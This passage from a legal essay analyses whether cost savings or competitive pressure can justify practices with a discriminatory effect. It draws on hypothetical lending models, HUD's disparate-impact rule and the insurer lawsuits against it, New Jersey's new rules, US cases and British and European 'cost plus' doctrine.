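| Profit under Model A | $10 million | $10 million | $200,000 |
| Normal return | $6 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| Profit compared with normal return | $4 million above | Equal | $5.8 million below |
| Profit under Model B | $9.65 million | $9.65 million | Loss of $150,000 |
| Defence based on survival | Fails | Unclear | May succeed |
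| Defence based on ability to pay | Fails | May succeed | May succeed |
| Ayres's standard | Lender may cite the saving | Lender may cite the saving | Lender may cite the saving |

The survival standard is hard to apply to the middle column. With Model B the lender would still make $9.65 million a year and pay all its bills, but its investors could earn slightly more elsewhere. The lender would be in no danger over a year or two, but it might disappear over twenty years in a perfectly competitive market. A court would therefore have to choose a period before it could apply the standard.

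In the last column, Model B turns a small profit into a loss. Charging $3 more per loan would cover the loss if no borrowers left, so the lender's defence depends on whether they would. The lender was already earning $5.8 million less than a normal return before anyone proposed Model B. Switching would increase that shortfall to $6.15 million. Model B would account for less than 6% of the total, so if the lender fails, Model B will probably not be the main cause.

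Under Ayres's standard, all three lenders may cite the saving because it comes from lower costs. A court would still have to decide whether $350,000 is enough to justify the disparity.

### The insurers' case against HUD

Insurers have made the competition argument in two lawsuits against HUD's discriminatory-effects rule, which HUD first issued in 2013 and restored in 2023. Homeowners insurers set premiums using factors correlated with past losses, such as a house's building materials or its distance from a fire hydrant. According to Pallmeyer (2024) in *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Todman*, insurers argued that they must match prices to each customer's risk to remain solvent in a competitive market. They warned that otherwise they would overcharge low-risk customers and drive them away, raising premiums for everyone else.

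Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 houses. Half have expected losses of $600 a year and half have expected losses of $1,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge at least $800. A rival that can tell them apart offers the owners of the safer houses a premium of $650, and they switch. The first insurer now collects $800 from each remaining customer and expects to pay out $1,000, so it loses $100,000 a year on the 500 houses it has left.

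This argument is stronger than the lender's, because the insurer's losses grow as its best customers leave, while Model B costs a fairly steady $7 a loan. But it still depends on the rival keeping the factor. If every insurer had to give it up, none could use it to pick out the safer houses. Some owners of those houses might buy less cover at $800, which would push premiums up, but most people with a mortgage have to insure. Differences between state laws would not help the rival much, since companies competing to insure the same house generally face the same state's law.

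HUD answered mainly that insurers exaggerated how much of their business depends on objective risk. Insurers had once refused cover because of a house's age, value or location, even though data showed that the risk of loss did not justify these restrictions. Marketing and claims handling involve no calculation of risk, and managers may override the calculations used in pricing. HUD added that an insurer could defend a risk-based practice as a business necessity unless a less discriminatory alternative existed. The insurers replied that any alternative would measure a different risk.

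HUD also gave the example of price optimisation, in which an insurer sets a customer's price above or below its estimate of what that customer will cost, depending on how strongly customers react to price changes. Ayres's standard separates this practice from ordinary risk pricing quite well. An insurer facing real competition would still want to know which houses are likely to burn, but it would earn little by charging loyal customers more than it costs to insure them. Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer noted, though, that HUD had not explained how price optimisation in particular harms protected groups.

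The trade association had won a partial victory in 2014, when Judge Amy St. Eve found that HUD had not dealt with the substance of its concerns, which HUD had covered in about half a page. In 2023 HUD spent seventeen pages on insurance, and in March 2024 Judge Pallmeyer upheld the rule. HUD had argued that insurers had not collapsed in Connecticut, California and Ohio, where state law allowed similar claims, but she thought three states too few to prove much. She also found HUD's comparison with mortgage lending unsupported. The insurers' evidence was weaker still, because they relied on statements from 2014 and offered nothing newer on what the rule had cost them. She concluded that HUD could reasonably find no "existential threat to the industry".

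That conclusion comes closer to the survival standard than most rulings do, but it concerns the industry as a whole. Pallmeyer was reviewing only whether HUD had explained its rule reasonably, and she did not decide whether competition makes any particular practice necessary. HUD knew of no disparate-impact claim against an insurer that had gone to trial on its merits. Several insurers settled instead. Nationwide agreed in 1997 to revise its rules on the age and value of houses, and Allstate changed its credit-scoring formula under a settlement that a court approved in 2007. Both companies stayed in business, which suggests that they could manage without the old practices. However, an insurer that settles can choose changes it can afford, so these examples are weak evidence of what a court could safely order.

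Insurers also have a defence that does not depend on business necessity. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 keeps general federal laws from interfering with state insurance regulation. In *Ojo v. Farmers Group* (2011), the Texas Supreme Court held that state law permits race-neutral credit scoring even if it has a racially disparate impact, so the federal claim failed. Pallmeyer accepted HUD's plan to resolve such conflicts case by case. Insurance commissioners from four states had argued that the rule would disrupt their systems, while attorneys general from fourteen states and the District of Columbia supported it.

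The second lawsuit, by the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, also failed in the federal trial court in Washington. ABA Banking Journal (2023) reports that the court rejected all four of the association's arguments. One was that insurers who ignore race would have to start collecting data on it.

Both associations appealed. The Seventh Circuit heard the first appeal in January 2025. *7th Circ. Mulls Preemption Of HUD's Disparate-Impact Rule* (Bott, 2025) reports that one judge found it odd to attack the whole rule at once, since that would require "a 50-state survey to adjudicate". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's web page on the case, *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Todman* (2024), lists that appeal as pending, and no decision appears to have followed. In the second appeal, HUD told the court in December 2025 that it still intended to reconsider the rule.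 In *Trump Administration Likely to Shield Property Insurers From ‘Disparate Impact’ Liability*, ArentFox Schiff expects a new HUD rule to make the appeal moot.

If HUD deletes the rule, as it has since proposed, the insurers may escape it without a final decision on their arguments. But private customers can still sue despite the administration's change of policy, as ArentFox Schiff points out, so an insurer may have to prove that a pricing factor is necessary anyway.

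### What a court would have to find out

To apply the survival standard, a court would need several years of accounts, because a single year would be misleading, especially for an insurer that has just paid hurricane claims. It would also need to know how much capital the firm uses and what investors earn on similar risks. The firm controls some of this evidence, since it can reduce its reported profit by paying its executives more or buying services from a parent company. And a firm that proved it was close to failing would still have to show that adopting the alternative would cause it to fail, and that it could not save the same money elsewhere.

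Merger law shows how demanding such proof can be. A company that wants to merge with a competitor can argue that it would otherwise go out of business. It generally has to show a grave probability of failure, little prospect of a successful reorganisation and no other suitable buyer, which few companies manage to do.

Market power is hard to prove too. Antitrust courts rarely measure a competitive price directly, and economists disagree about how to identify that price. Courts usually define a market and calculate the firm's share of it instead. High profits are ambiguous evidence, since they may come from good management or an unusually good year. Evidence about entry helps, because high profits should not last if new lenders can easily open and attract borrowers. Profits that stay high for a decade therefore suggest that something is keeping rivals out.

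The most useful evidence is often what rivals do. If a lender of similar size uses a model like B and earns a normal return, the defendant will struggle to argue that it could not survive using B. If no such rival exists, that is weaker evidence that the defendant needs its current model, because the other lenders may never have looked for an alternative. Rivals treat their models and margins as confidential, so the parties may need court orders to obtain the information.

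Ayres's standard can require less evidence in a pricing case. A court could compare what two groups of borrowers pay with what they cost to serve, and ask whether those who pay more could have found a better offer. It would not have to calculate the lender's total return on capital. When a lender chooses between two models, the court could ask whether the saving from the cheaper one comes from lower costs or from customers who have nowhere else to go.

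The survival standard and the argument from ability to pay both give a weak firm a wider defence than a strong one. Congress has sometimes chosen a rule of this kind. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may refuse an accommodation that would cause undue hardship, and its financial resources help to determine what counts as hardship. Title VII's disparate-impact provision has no similar language. Under either approach, the same model could be lawful at a struggling lender and unlawful at a profitable one, so a rejected applicant's claim would depend on the lender's finances. A firm weakened by its own mismanagement would also get a wider defence.

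Small firms have a better claim to different treatment because some costs are the same however few customers a firm has. If Model B had a flat licence fee of $50,000 a year, a lender making 50,000 loans a year would pay $1 a loan, while one making 1,000 would pay $50. A court can account for that difference by looking at what the alternative costs each lender per loan, without considering either lender's wealth.

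## Whether an alternative that costs more still counts

When the applicants propose Model B as a less discriminatory alternative, the lender will object that it costs $350,000 more a year. No federal civil-rights statute specifies how a court should weigh that objection. The Supreme Court has said that cost is relevant but hasn't explained how much is too much. HUD, which has tried hardest to be precise, has changed its position twice.

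### The cost sentence in *Watson*

In *Albemarle* (1975), the Supreme Court let a plaintiff win at the last step by showing that another test, without a similar racial effect, would also serve the employer's interest in "efficient and trustworthy workmanship". The justices did not mention cost, although an employer can argue that "efficient" includes it.

Justice O'Connor's plurality opinion in *Watson* (1988) treated cost as part of effectiveness. She wrote that the "cost or other burdens" of an alternative are relevant to whether it would be "equally as effective" in serving the employer's goals. An alternative that picks equally good workers for more money may therefore count as less effective. A year later, Justice White's majority opinion in *Wards Cove* adopted her sentence and required alternatives to be equally effective. He added that judges should take care before making an employer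 adopt a plaintiff's proposal.

Neither opinion established that an extra cost, however small, defeats an alternative. A court can treat cost as relevant and still find the difference too small to rule the alternative out.

In the 1991 Act, Congress neither defined an alternative practice nor mentioned its cost. It told courts to apply the law as it stood on the day before *Wards Cove*, when *Watson* was almost a year old. Employers can therefore argue that the Act preserved O'Connor's sentence in *Watson*. Plaintiffs can reply that she wrote that part of her opinion for a plurality, so it never became binding law. The employers' argument is good enough to let a court consider cost. It gives weaker support for strictly requiring equal effectiveness, because the majority imposed that requirement in *Wards Cove*, one day after the Act's cutoff.

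The Supreme Court's later wording is looser. In *Ricci* and *Inclusive Communities*, it described an alternative as one that has less disparate impact and serves the defendant's "legitimate needs". Several appeals courts have still required alternatives to be equally effective, or nearly so.

The Uniform Guidelines compare alternatives by their validity, which doesn't depend on price. If one typing test costs $5 a candidate, another costs $30, and both predict typing speed equally well, they are equally valid. Under O'Connor's sentence, an employer could still argue that the $30 test is less effective because it costs more.

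### HUD's three versions

HUD's *Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Discriminatory Effects Standard* (2013) let a plaintiff win by proving that another practice with a less discriminatory effect could serve the defendant's interests. Some commenters wanted HUD to add that the alternative must be "equally effective". HUD refused, because its text already required the alternative to serve those interests. HUD also rejected a proposal more favourable to plaintiffs, which would have made a defendant liable unless the alternative imposed an "undue hardship". The New Jersey State Bar Association (2024) later quoted that proposal in a letter about its own state's rules. Courts therefore had to decide how to treat an alternative that costs more but causes no such hardship.

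In 2020 HUD sided with defendants. Its new rule required the plaintiff to prove that the alternative would serve the defendant's interest in an "equally effective manner without imposing materially greater costs" or other material burdens, as quoted in Orrick's *HUD Finalizes New Disparate Impact Regulation* (2020). An alternative that cost slightly more could therefore still count, but only if it was equally effective.

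HUD also wrote a defence suited to predictive models. ABA Banking Journal explains that a defendant could win by showing that its practice predicts an outcome, that it has a valid interest in the prediction, and that the predicted outcome does not have a disparate impact. The plaintiff could overcome this defence by showing that a less discriminatory practice would produce the same outcome without materially greater cost.

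Fair-housing groups sued over the 2020 rule that October. ACLU's *OCA v. Carson Complaint* (2020) alleges that every court to address the question had refused to require that an alternative be equally effective and cost no materially more, and that no defendant had been bold enough to suggest it. That claim is too strong if employment cases count, since *Wards Cove* required alternatives to be equally effective and treated cost as part of effectiveness.

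The 2020 rule never took effect, and HUD dropped the cost test in 2023 when it restored the 2013 text. Commenters had urged HUD to keep the phrase "equally effective", but HUD answered that the Supreme Court had not used it in *Inclusive Communities*, even though the Court cited *Wards Cove* there. Later that year, a federal court in Washington rejected the mutual insurers' challenge and also declined to read the phrase into the Fair Housing Act. The 2023 text still applies while HUD's proposal to delete it is pending.

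### New Jersey's answer

New Jersey faced the same dispute and resolved more of it. The state's Division on Civil Rights enforces the Law Against Discrimination, which covers employment, housing, credit, contracting and places open to the public. The Division's original draft rules, *Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2024), required a plaintiff's alternative to be "equally effective". The state bar association asked the Division to remove or explain the phrase, and the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey warned that defendants might use it to refuse any alternative that was somewhat more burdensome. In November 2024 the Division proposed deleting the phrase (New Jersey Division on Civil Rights, 2024), and the final rules took effect without it on 15 December 2025.

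The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights explains the deletion in *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025). An alternative may still make the defendant liable even if it takes "somewhat more labor, time, and resources", is less efficient, or costs more. The Division's standard example is assessing applicants individually instead of rejecting them automatically. According to Insider NJ's *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules*, the state has this alternative in mind for a landlord who rejects everyone with a credit score below 600.

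The New Jersey Apartment Association objected that individual assessments would cause delay and expense and raise rents. The Division replied that landlords who judge more carefully who can pay should lose less to unpaid rent. Neither side gave figures. For example, a landlord who spent half an hour on each of 100 low-scoring applicants a year, at $40 an hour, would pay $2,000. Avoiding one bad tenancy could easily save that much, but the extra review might not show the landlord which tenancy to avoid.

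The Division set no upper limit on cost. The word "somewhat" appears in its explanation, but the rules themselves require only a case-specific, factual inquiry. The Apartment Association feared that a landlord would lose even if the alternative imposed materially greater costs. The Division answered that an alternative must still "actually serve" the landlord's interest. That requirement excludes ineffective alternatives but not effective ones that are very expensive. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025) tells lenders that alternatives need not be identical in cost. Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate Impact Rules* (2025) calls the deleted phrase helpful to employers but expresses less certainty about the practical effect of deleting it.

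A defendant might also have trouble relying on the saving at all. The state requires a "substantial" interest, which the Division defines as a core interest directly related to what the organisation does. A lender's core interests plainly include getting loans repaid, but might not include saving 50 cents on each application.

The Division dismisses *Wards Cove* because of the 1991 Act's cut-off date and cites *Watson* on statistics, but never addresses O'Connor's sentence on cost. This omission matters less than it would for a federal agency, since New Jersey may protect people more than federal law does.

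In employment, contracting and public accommodations cases, the complainant must show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, while in housing and housing finance cases the defendant must show that none exists. Both sides must use empirical evidence, meaning evidence that is not speculative. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights puts the burden on housing providers partly because they hold the information, and partly because landlords have lawyers in 90% of eviction cases and tenants in under 10%.

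The state's bankers objected that they would have to prove that no workable alternative exists, and asked to be required only to search for one. The Division lets a defendant present the options it considered and its reasons for rejecting them as part of its proof, but a search that missed a workable alternative would not be a defence.

A mortgage lender therefore has to prove that Model B would not serve its interests, and a lack of reliable figures on B's cost would hurt the lender's case. It is less clear who has the burden of proof for a car loan. The Division says its rules cover all credit, but the provisions on proof do not mention non-housing loans. It also declined to extend the housing burden to other fields without precedent, so the burden of proof on the alternative would probably fall on the car buyer.

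### Four rules for the same $350,000

The positions in these texts, taken to their logical ends, give four rules.

Under an any-cost rule, which takes "equally effective" literally, an alternative fails if it costs the defendant anything extra. The lender would win whether the alternative cost an extra $350,000 or an extra $1. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion comes close to this rule because it requires equal effectiveness and defers to the employer on debatable costs.

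A rule that no costlier alternative counts is easy to apply, and it keeps judges from redesigning businesses they do not understand. But switching practices nearly always costs something, so a defendant could defeat almost any alternative by pointing to that cost. Congress is unlikely to have kept the last step of the claim, and defined its procedure, if it expected defendants to win there every time.

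Under a material-cost rule, an extra cost defeats the alternative only if it is substantial. HUD's 2020 text is the nearest example. The lender would stress that $350,000 is a lot of money, and the applicants would reply that it is 3.5% of profit. The case is close, and the lender may win if the applicants have to prove that the cost is not material. The lender would have a stronger case under HUD's full 2020 test, because Model B produces 50 more defaults and so is not equally effective, whatever it costs. A material-cost rule spares defendants serious expense without letting them reject an alternative over a trivial cost. Its weakness is that it does not account for what the money achieves. The $350,000 would be equally material if Model B approved 16 more Black applicants instead of 1,600.

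Under a reasonable-cost rule, the court asks whether the defendant should have to bear the cost, given how much the alternative reduces the disparity. The old Regulation B suggested this rule, because its test was whether a creditor could "reasonably" meet its need by less disparate means. New Jersey's explanation is also consistent with the rule. The applicants would probably win, because Model B reduces the disparity substantially and leaves the lender with most of its profit. But a different judge might disagree, and the lender would not know the outcome in advance.

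Finally, a court could hold that cost alone never defeats an alternative. *Robinson* comes closest to this rule, although its footnote on dollar cost only prevents a defendant from relying on cost by itself. Under the rule, the lender could not reject Model B just because it costs $50,000 to run. The other $300,000 comes from prediction errors, which the lender would describe as worse prediction. If the court accepts that description, the lender may win by arguing that Model B does not do the job equally well. The rule therefore gives an advantage to defendants who can present their costs as a loss of accuracy.

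The table adds two variations. In the first, Model B predicts as well as Model A but costs $50,000 more to run. In the second, the alternative is to have an employee review every application by hand, at $40 each, with no change in defaults. Reviewing 100,000 applications would cost $4 million, or 40% of profit.

| Rule | $50,000, all operating cost | $350,000, mostly error cost | $4 million, all operating cost |
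|---|---|---|---|
| Any extra cost defeats the alternative | Lender wins | Lender wins | Lender wins |
| Only a material cost does | Applicants win | Close | Lender wins |
| Only an unreasonable cost does | Applicants win | Applicants probably win | Lender probably wins |
| Cost alone never does | Applicants win | Depends whether extra defaults count as a cost | Applicants win |

The outer columns show why the two absolute rules are hard to defend. The rule that any extra cost disqualifies an alternative lets a lender keep a much larger disparity to save half of one per cent of its profit. The rule that ignores cost makes a lender give up 40% of its profit, and it might then stop lending altogether. Neither rule fits *Watson*, because a court that must treat cost as relevant can't ignore it or treat every dollar as decisive. The Supreme Court has not decided whether federal employment law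 should use a material-cost or a reasonable-cost standard.

### When defendants pleaded cost

The Supreme Court spoke most firmly against a cost defence in a disparate-treatment case, *City of Los Angeles Department of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978). The Department made women pay 14.84% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average and so draw their pensions for longer. It argued that the difference reflected real costs. The Court ruled for the women and observed that neither Congress nor the courts had recognised a cost-justification defence under Title VII.

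That passage does not apply easily to disparate-impact cases, although plaintiffs often quote it in them. The Department charged each woman more because of her sex, regardless of how long she would live, whereas a disparate-impact defendant has used a neutral practice, which the statute expressly allows it to justify. The Court in *Manhart* also considered cost when deciding the remedy. It refused to order refunds of the women's past contributions, partly because sudden retroactive liability could endanger pension funds across the country.

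Two cases about Chicago police promotions concern the alternative itself. In *Allen v. City of Chicago* (2003), Black and Hispanic officers challenged the 1998 process for choosing sergeants. Candidates had to pass a written test. The city then filled up to 30% of vacancies on merit, as judged by superiors, and the rest in order of scores on a further exercise. The officers proposed relying more on merit and less on the written test. The Seventh Circuit ruled for the city, mainly because the officers had no evidence that their method would produce equally well-qualified sergeants.

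*Adams v. City of Chicago* (2006) concerned an earlier examination, from 1994, after which the city promoted officers to sergeant strictly by score. The officers who sued argued that the city should have filled 30% of the places on merit, as it later did. Chicago already promoted some detectives that way, and in early 1997 a panel recommended doing the same for sergeants, shortly before the city made another round of promotions from the old list. A divided Seventh Circuit ruled for the city because the officers had not shown that a workable method of judging merit for sergeants was available in time.

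Neither decision depended on a dollar figure. *Adams* still bears on cost, because developing a new selection method takes time and money. The court treated an alternative the city had not yet developed as unavailable, so it did not have to decide whether the cost of developing it was reasonable. A lender could use the same reasoning against a model that nobody had built when the lender made the disputed decisions. The reasoning also favours an employer that never investigates alternatives, because that employer will have none ready to adopt.

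Plaintiffs did better in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016). From 1999 to 2006, Boston tested police officers' hair for cocaine. About 1.3% of Black officers' tests were positive, compared with just under 0.3% of white officers'. The officers argued that the test could mistake external contamination for drug use, particularly in Black people's hair. The First Circuit agreed with the city that the test was job related and consistent with business necessity, but sent the case back to consider an alternative in which the city would follow a positive hair test with a series of random urine tests before deciding that the officer used cocaine.

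This alternative would have cost more than the hair test alone. But only around 85 tests were positive in eight years, so the city would have had few officers to follow up. The First Circuit thought a jury could find that the combination would catch drug users as well as the hair test and wrongly accuse fewer people. The city settled in 2023 for $2.6 million. *Jones* is useful to plaintiffs because the officers proposed a second check only for those who tested positive. A lender could run its cheap model on everyone and pay for a better one only for the applicants it was about to reject.

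The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Southwest Fair Housing Council v. Maricopa Domestic Water Improvement District* (2021). A small water district in Arizona raised the refundable deposit for new customers in public housing from $55 to $180, after the county that owned the housing said it was not liable for tenants' unpaid bills. Other customers paid the lower deposit. The plaintiffs showed that the increase fell disproportionately on Black and Native American tenants and on single mothers. The court accepted that the district had a legitimate interest in avoiding losses. It ruled for the district because the plaintiffs had not proved that other ways of protecting the district against unpaid bills would work equally well.

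*NAACP v. North Hudson Regional Fire & Rescue* (2011), a Third Circuit decision that the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights cites, comes closest to requiring extra effort from an employer. A New Jersey fire service hired only local residents and defended the rule as a way to recruit Spanish speakers in an area that was 69% Hispanic. The court agreed that the service could seek out bilingual candidates directly. As the Division points out, this would probably take more time but would probably also find more Spanish speakers, so it was arguably a better way to recruit them.

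None of these courts had to rule on an alternative that worked equally well but had a known, significant extra cost. The defendants in *Allen* and *Maricopa* won because the plaintiffs lacked evidence that their proposals would work, and the officers in *Jones* avoided a similar defeat with a proposal that was cheap and plausibly more accurate. A plaintiff with Model B's figures would raise the cost question much more clearly than any of them did, although the lender could argue from the 50 extra defaults that Model B performs worse.

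### Weighing the harm against the saving

A court applying a reasonable-cost rule compares the saving with the disparity, often without acknowledging it. Some scholars want courts to make this comparison openly. Gillis's proposal to judge price discrimination under the laws on unfair practices could also apply to a choice between models.

Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition". A rejected applicant may have to borrow elsewhere on worse terms, and can avoid Model A only by not applying. The lender would answer that consumers benefit because its saving lowers prices by up to $7 a loan.

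Supporters of weighing can point out that courts have done it before in discrimination cases. In *Robinson*, the employer's purpose had to be compelling enough to outweigh the racial effect. In *Huntington Branch, NAACP v. Town of Huntington* (1988), about a New York town that kept apartment buildings out of white neighbourhoods, the Second Circuit weighed the discriminatory effect against the town's justifications, though it later adopted HUD's three steps. A judge who calls a cost "material" is also judging its importance, but need not explain why. If judges had to state how much an alternative would reduce the disparity and at what cost, appeal courts could check their reasoning and firms could learn from earlier cases. A small saving might then justify a slight disparity but not a severe one.

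If each rejection costs an applicant $500 in extra interest elsewhere, a court that only added up consumers' losses would choose Model A. Model A rejects 1,600 Black applicants whom Model B would approve, and they lose $800,000 a year, more than twice the lender's saving. Model B makes the same number of loans, so it rejects 1,600 white applicants whom Model A would approve, and they also lose $800,000. The two groups' losses are equal, but Model B leaves 50 more borrowers in default.

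To choose Model B, the court has to treat the disparity as a harm in itself, beyond the money that each person loses. There is good reason to do so, because repeated rejections of the same group keep its members from building credit records and buying homes, and may extend the effects of earlier discrimination. But that harm has no market price. Consumer-protection law isn't much help either, because Congress allows the Federal Trade Commission to consider established public policy as evidence of unfairness but not as the primary basis for finding it.

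Critics object that if courts weigh cost, judges would be setting a price on discrimination. Switching to Model B costs the lender about $219 for each additional Black applicant it approves. If a court finds that cost reasonable, the next lender will ask about $400, and eventually lenders will know roughly how much they must save before they may keep a disparity. They might then treat the law as a fee. A person's claim under civil-rights law usually does not depend on how much it costs to respect, which was the point of the passage in *Manhart*.

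Weighing totals also disadvantages small groups. If 500 Native American applicants faced the same gap as the lender's 20,000 Black applicants, an improvement of eight percentage points would mean 40 more approvals instead of 1,600. A model with a fixed extra cost of $50,000 a year would cost about $31 per additional approval for the larger group and $1,250 for the smaller one. Each rejected applicant would suffer the same harm, but the smaller group would be much more likely to lose. A court could reduce this problem by considering the gap in approval rates as well as the number of people affected.

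The objection to pricing applies to the other rules as well. A judge who lets the lender keep Model A because any extra cost is too much has decided that 1,600 approvals are not worth even a dollar of the lender's money. A material-cost rule also implies a price. Only a rule that ignores cost avoids the objection, but it would require the $4 million manual review. The critics have a stronger case against publishing a figure, since lenders could plan around it. A judge can avoid this by giving reasons, including the cost and the reduction in disparity, without converting the disparity into dollars.

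It is doubtful that existing consumer law could support such a test. In March 2022 the CFPB told its examiners to treat discrimination as an unfair practice across consumer finance, but a federal court in Texas ruled in September 2023 that Congress had not given the bureau that power. Open weighing at the federal level would therefore probably need a new statute or a court willing to treat it as part of the disparate-impact test, as the Second Circuit did in 1988.

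## How British and European courts treat cost as a justification

British and European courts weigh a practice's benefits against its discriminatory effect. They call disparate impact "indirect discrimination", an idea that European law borrowed from *Griggs*. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the defendant shows that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", a defence known as objective justification. The courts have held that saving money cannot by itself be the legitimate aim, a point that American courts have left open.

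### A department store's pension scheme

Karin Weber von Hartz worked for fifteen years as a sales assistant at Bilka, a German department store chain, the last four part-time. Bilka refused her a company pension because part-timers qualified only if they had worked full-time for at least fifteen years. She argued that this harmed women, who were more likely to work part-time. *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Darmon* (Darmon, 1985), written for the European Court of Justice, sets out Bilka's answer. The company said it preferred full-time staff and wanted to make part-time work less attractive, because part-timers tended to refuse work in the late afternoon and on Saturdays.

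In *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Weber von Hartz* (1986), the Court left the decision to the German courts but set the test they had to apply. The store's policy had to "correspond to a real need on the part of the undertaking" and be both appropriate and necessary for meeting that need. A shortage of staff on Saturdays would be a real need. Denying pensions to part-timers would be appropriate only if it led more people to work full-time, and necessary only if the store couldn't fill its Saturday shifts in a less discriminatory way, such as by paying more for them.

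The requirement of necessity is largely similar to the last step of an American claim, but the employer must prove necessity. British courts also compare the harm to the group with the employer's need. The employer may choose any legitimate aim, as Littleton Chambers' *Justifying austerity* explains, but the tribunal judges for itself whether the means are proportionate.

Money can be relevant under this test. The Court in *Bilka* referred to "objectively justified economic grounds", and a shop that cannot staff its busiest hours has an economic problem. Courts later limited the use of cost as a justification.

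### Job-sharers in Dublin

Kathleen Hill and Ann Stapleton were clerical assistants in the Irish civil service who each shared a job for two years, working alternate weeks. Each moved up the pay scale by one point a year, like full-time staff, and received half the salary for that point. When they became full-time, the government counted their two years as one. This moved Hill from the ninth point down to the eighth, so she earned less per hour than before. Women made up 99.2% of the clerical assistants who shared jobs.

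The government offered several justifications, including cost. In *Hill (Social policy)* (1998), the European Court of Justice rejected the cost justification, holding that an employer cannot justify such discrimination "solely on the ground that avoidance of such discrimination would involve increased costs". The Court gave no reasons, and British judges have argued about the word "solely" ever since.

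In *Helga Kutz-Bauer v Freie und Hansestadt Hamburg* (2003), the European Court of Justice repeated the rule that cost alone cannot justify indirect sex discrimination. Hamburg's part-time work scheme for older public employees excluded anyone entitled to a full pension. Those excluded at 60 were almost all women, because most men had to wait until 65 for a full pension. Hamburg could not justify the exclusion by the expense of including them alone.

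In *Roks*, a Dutch benefits case of 1994, the Court reasoned that if budgets could justify discrimination by governments, the right to equal treatment would vary with the state of public finances. But a government may take its budget into account when it pursues another social aim. In 2014 the Court applied these principles to an Austrian rule on age that the government described as "motivated by budgetary consideration", according to agediscrimination.info's *Schmitzer v Bundesministerin für Inneres* (2014).

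The reasoning in *Roks* applies less well to private employers, since a firm can't raise taxes. But the Court has been wary of their financial justifications too. In a 2009 case about compulsory retirement, it distinguished social policy aims from an employer's private reasons, such as cutting costs or becoming more competitive. That passage concerns rules that openly treat people differently by age, so it does not rule out a competition defence for a neutral scoring model.

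### An expensive birthday

In *Cross v. British Airways* (2005), Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal took the European decisions to mean that an employer may rely on cost together with another justification but not on cost alone. Lawyers called this rule "cost plus". The Court of Appeal considered it in a case about a health-service manager.

Nigel Woodcock was chief executive of three local health bodies in Cumbria until a reorganisation abolished his post in 2006. He applied unsuccessfully for one of the new chief executive posts. His contract entitled him to a year's notice, but his new employer, Cumbria Primary Care Trust, delayed giving it, hoping he would find other work. He would turn 49 on 17 June 2007. If the Trust still employed him at 50, he could retire early on an enhanced pension that would cost it at least £500,000. The Trust had arranged to consult him about redundancy on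 6 June, but gave him notice on 23 May without waiting for the meeting.

Woodcock sued for direct age discrimination. Direct discrimination is roughly what Americans call disparate treatment, and British law does not normally let an employer justify it. Age is an exception, subject to the same test of legitimate aim and proportionate means. Woodcock lost at every level. In *Woodcock v Cumbria Primary Care Trust* (2012), Lord Justice Rimer accepted that saving money "without more" is not a legitimate aim. But he characterised the Trust's aim as dismissing a man whose job had disappeared, and held that the Trust could properly time the dismissal to avoid a pension that Woodcock had no right to expect.

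This is generous to the Trust, because redundancy explains why it dismissed Woodcock, but only the pension explains why it did so before consulting him. The Trust's chief executive agreed under cross-examination that by then Woodcock's age was the dominant factor. The Employment Appeal Tribunal had also noticed a point that neither side had raised, which was that the Trust could have held the consultation meeting on 6 June and still given notice before his birthday. It did not need to skip the consultation even to save the money. The Court of Appeal relied instead on a finding that consultation would have achieved nothing, because Woodcock wanted a chief executive's job and none was available.

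Employment lawyer Daniel Barnett told the Solicitors Journal that some employers could now defend claims "on the grounds that it is cheaper to discriminate than not to discriminate" (*Chief executive's age discrimination claim rejected*). That goes too far, because the court kept the rule that cost alone cannot justify discrimination. Agediscrimination.info's *Woodcock v Cumbria Primary Care Trust* more accurately reports that the court widened the defence by describing the employer's aim broadly.

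### Twenty-three years to the top of the scale

Craig Heskett, a probation officer in Kent, was in a pay band with 25 points. When he joined the band in 2008, staff moved up three points a year, so he could expect to reach the top in eight or nine years. In 2010 the government limited public-sector pay increases to 1% of total pay costs. The probation service and the unions then agreed to slow progression to one point a year, so Heskett would need 23 years in all to reach the top. Older colleagues were more likely to be at or near the top already. In 2016, aged 38, he claimed indirect age discrimination.

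Heskett also lost at every level. Lord Justice Underhill gave the leading judgment in *Heskett v. Secretary of State for Justice* (2020). As a barrister he had defended British Airways in *Cross* and argued that cost alone could be enough. As president of the Employment Appeal Tribunal he had heard Woodcock's first appeal and criticised "cost plus" for encouraging "artificial game-playing", in which the parties hunt for another factor to add to the cost. In *Heskett* he upheld the rule but disliked the "cost plus" label. He wrote that a tribunal should look at the whole picture, and that an employer cannot justify a practice if its only aim was to save money.

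The probation service passed this test because the government had cut its funding. Underhill held that an employer's need to live within its means can be a legitimate aim. Curtis (2020), in *Cost plus*, distinguishes an employer that wishes to reduce its costs from one that is in effect required to. In an example from Lewis Silkin's *Counting the cost*, an employer that pays part-timers less per hour just because it is cheaper fails the test.

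Underhill also took into account that the service intended the slower progression to be temporary and was working on a replacement. An employer may have to act quickly in a crisis, and a measure that is proportionate for a few years may not remain so indefinitely. A lender could use this argument to keep an existing model while it tests another, but not to keep it permanently.

### Whether the rule does any work

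Critics call the rule artificial because employers consider cost in almost every decision, and a good lawyer can usually describe a saving as something else. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, concludes that the rule "still stands, but rarely bites". Employers could also manipulate the idea of living within one's means. Heskett's legal employer was the Crown, which includes the Ministry of Justice that set the probation service's budget, so in a sense the employer imposed the limit on itself. A private company could do the same by giving its lending subsidiary a tight budget and letting the subsidiary argue that it couldn't afford to spend more.

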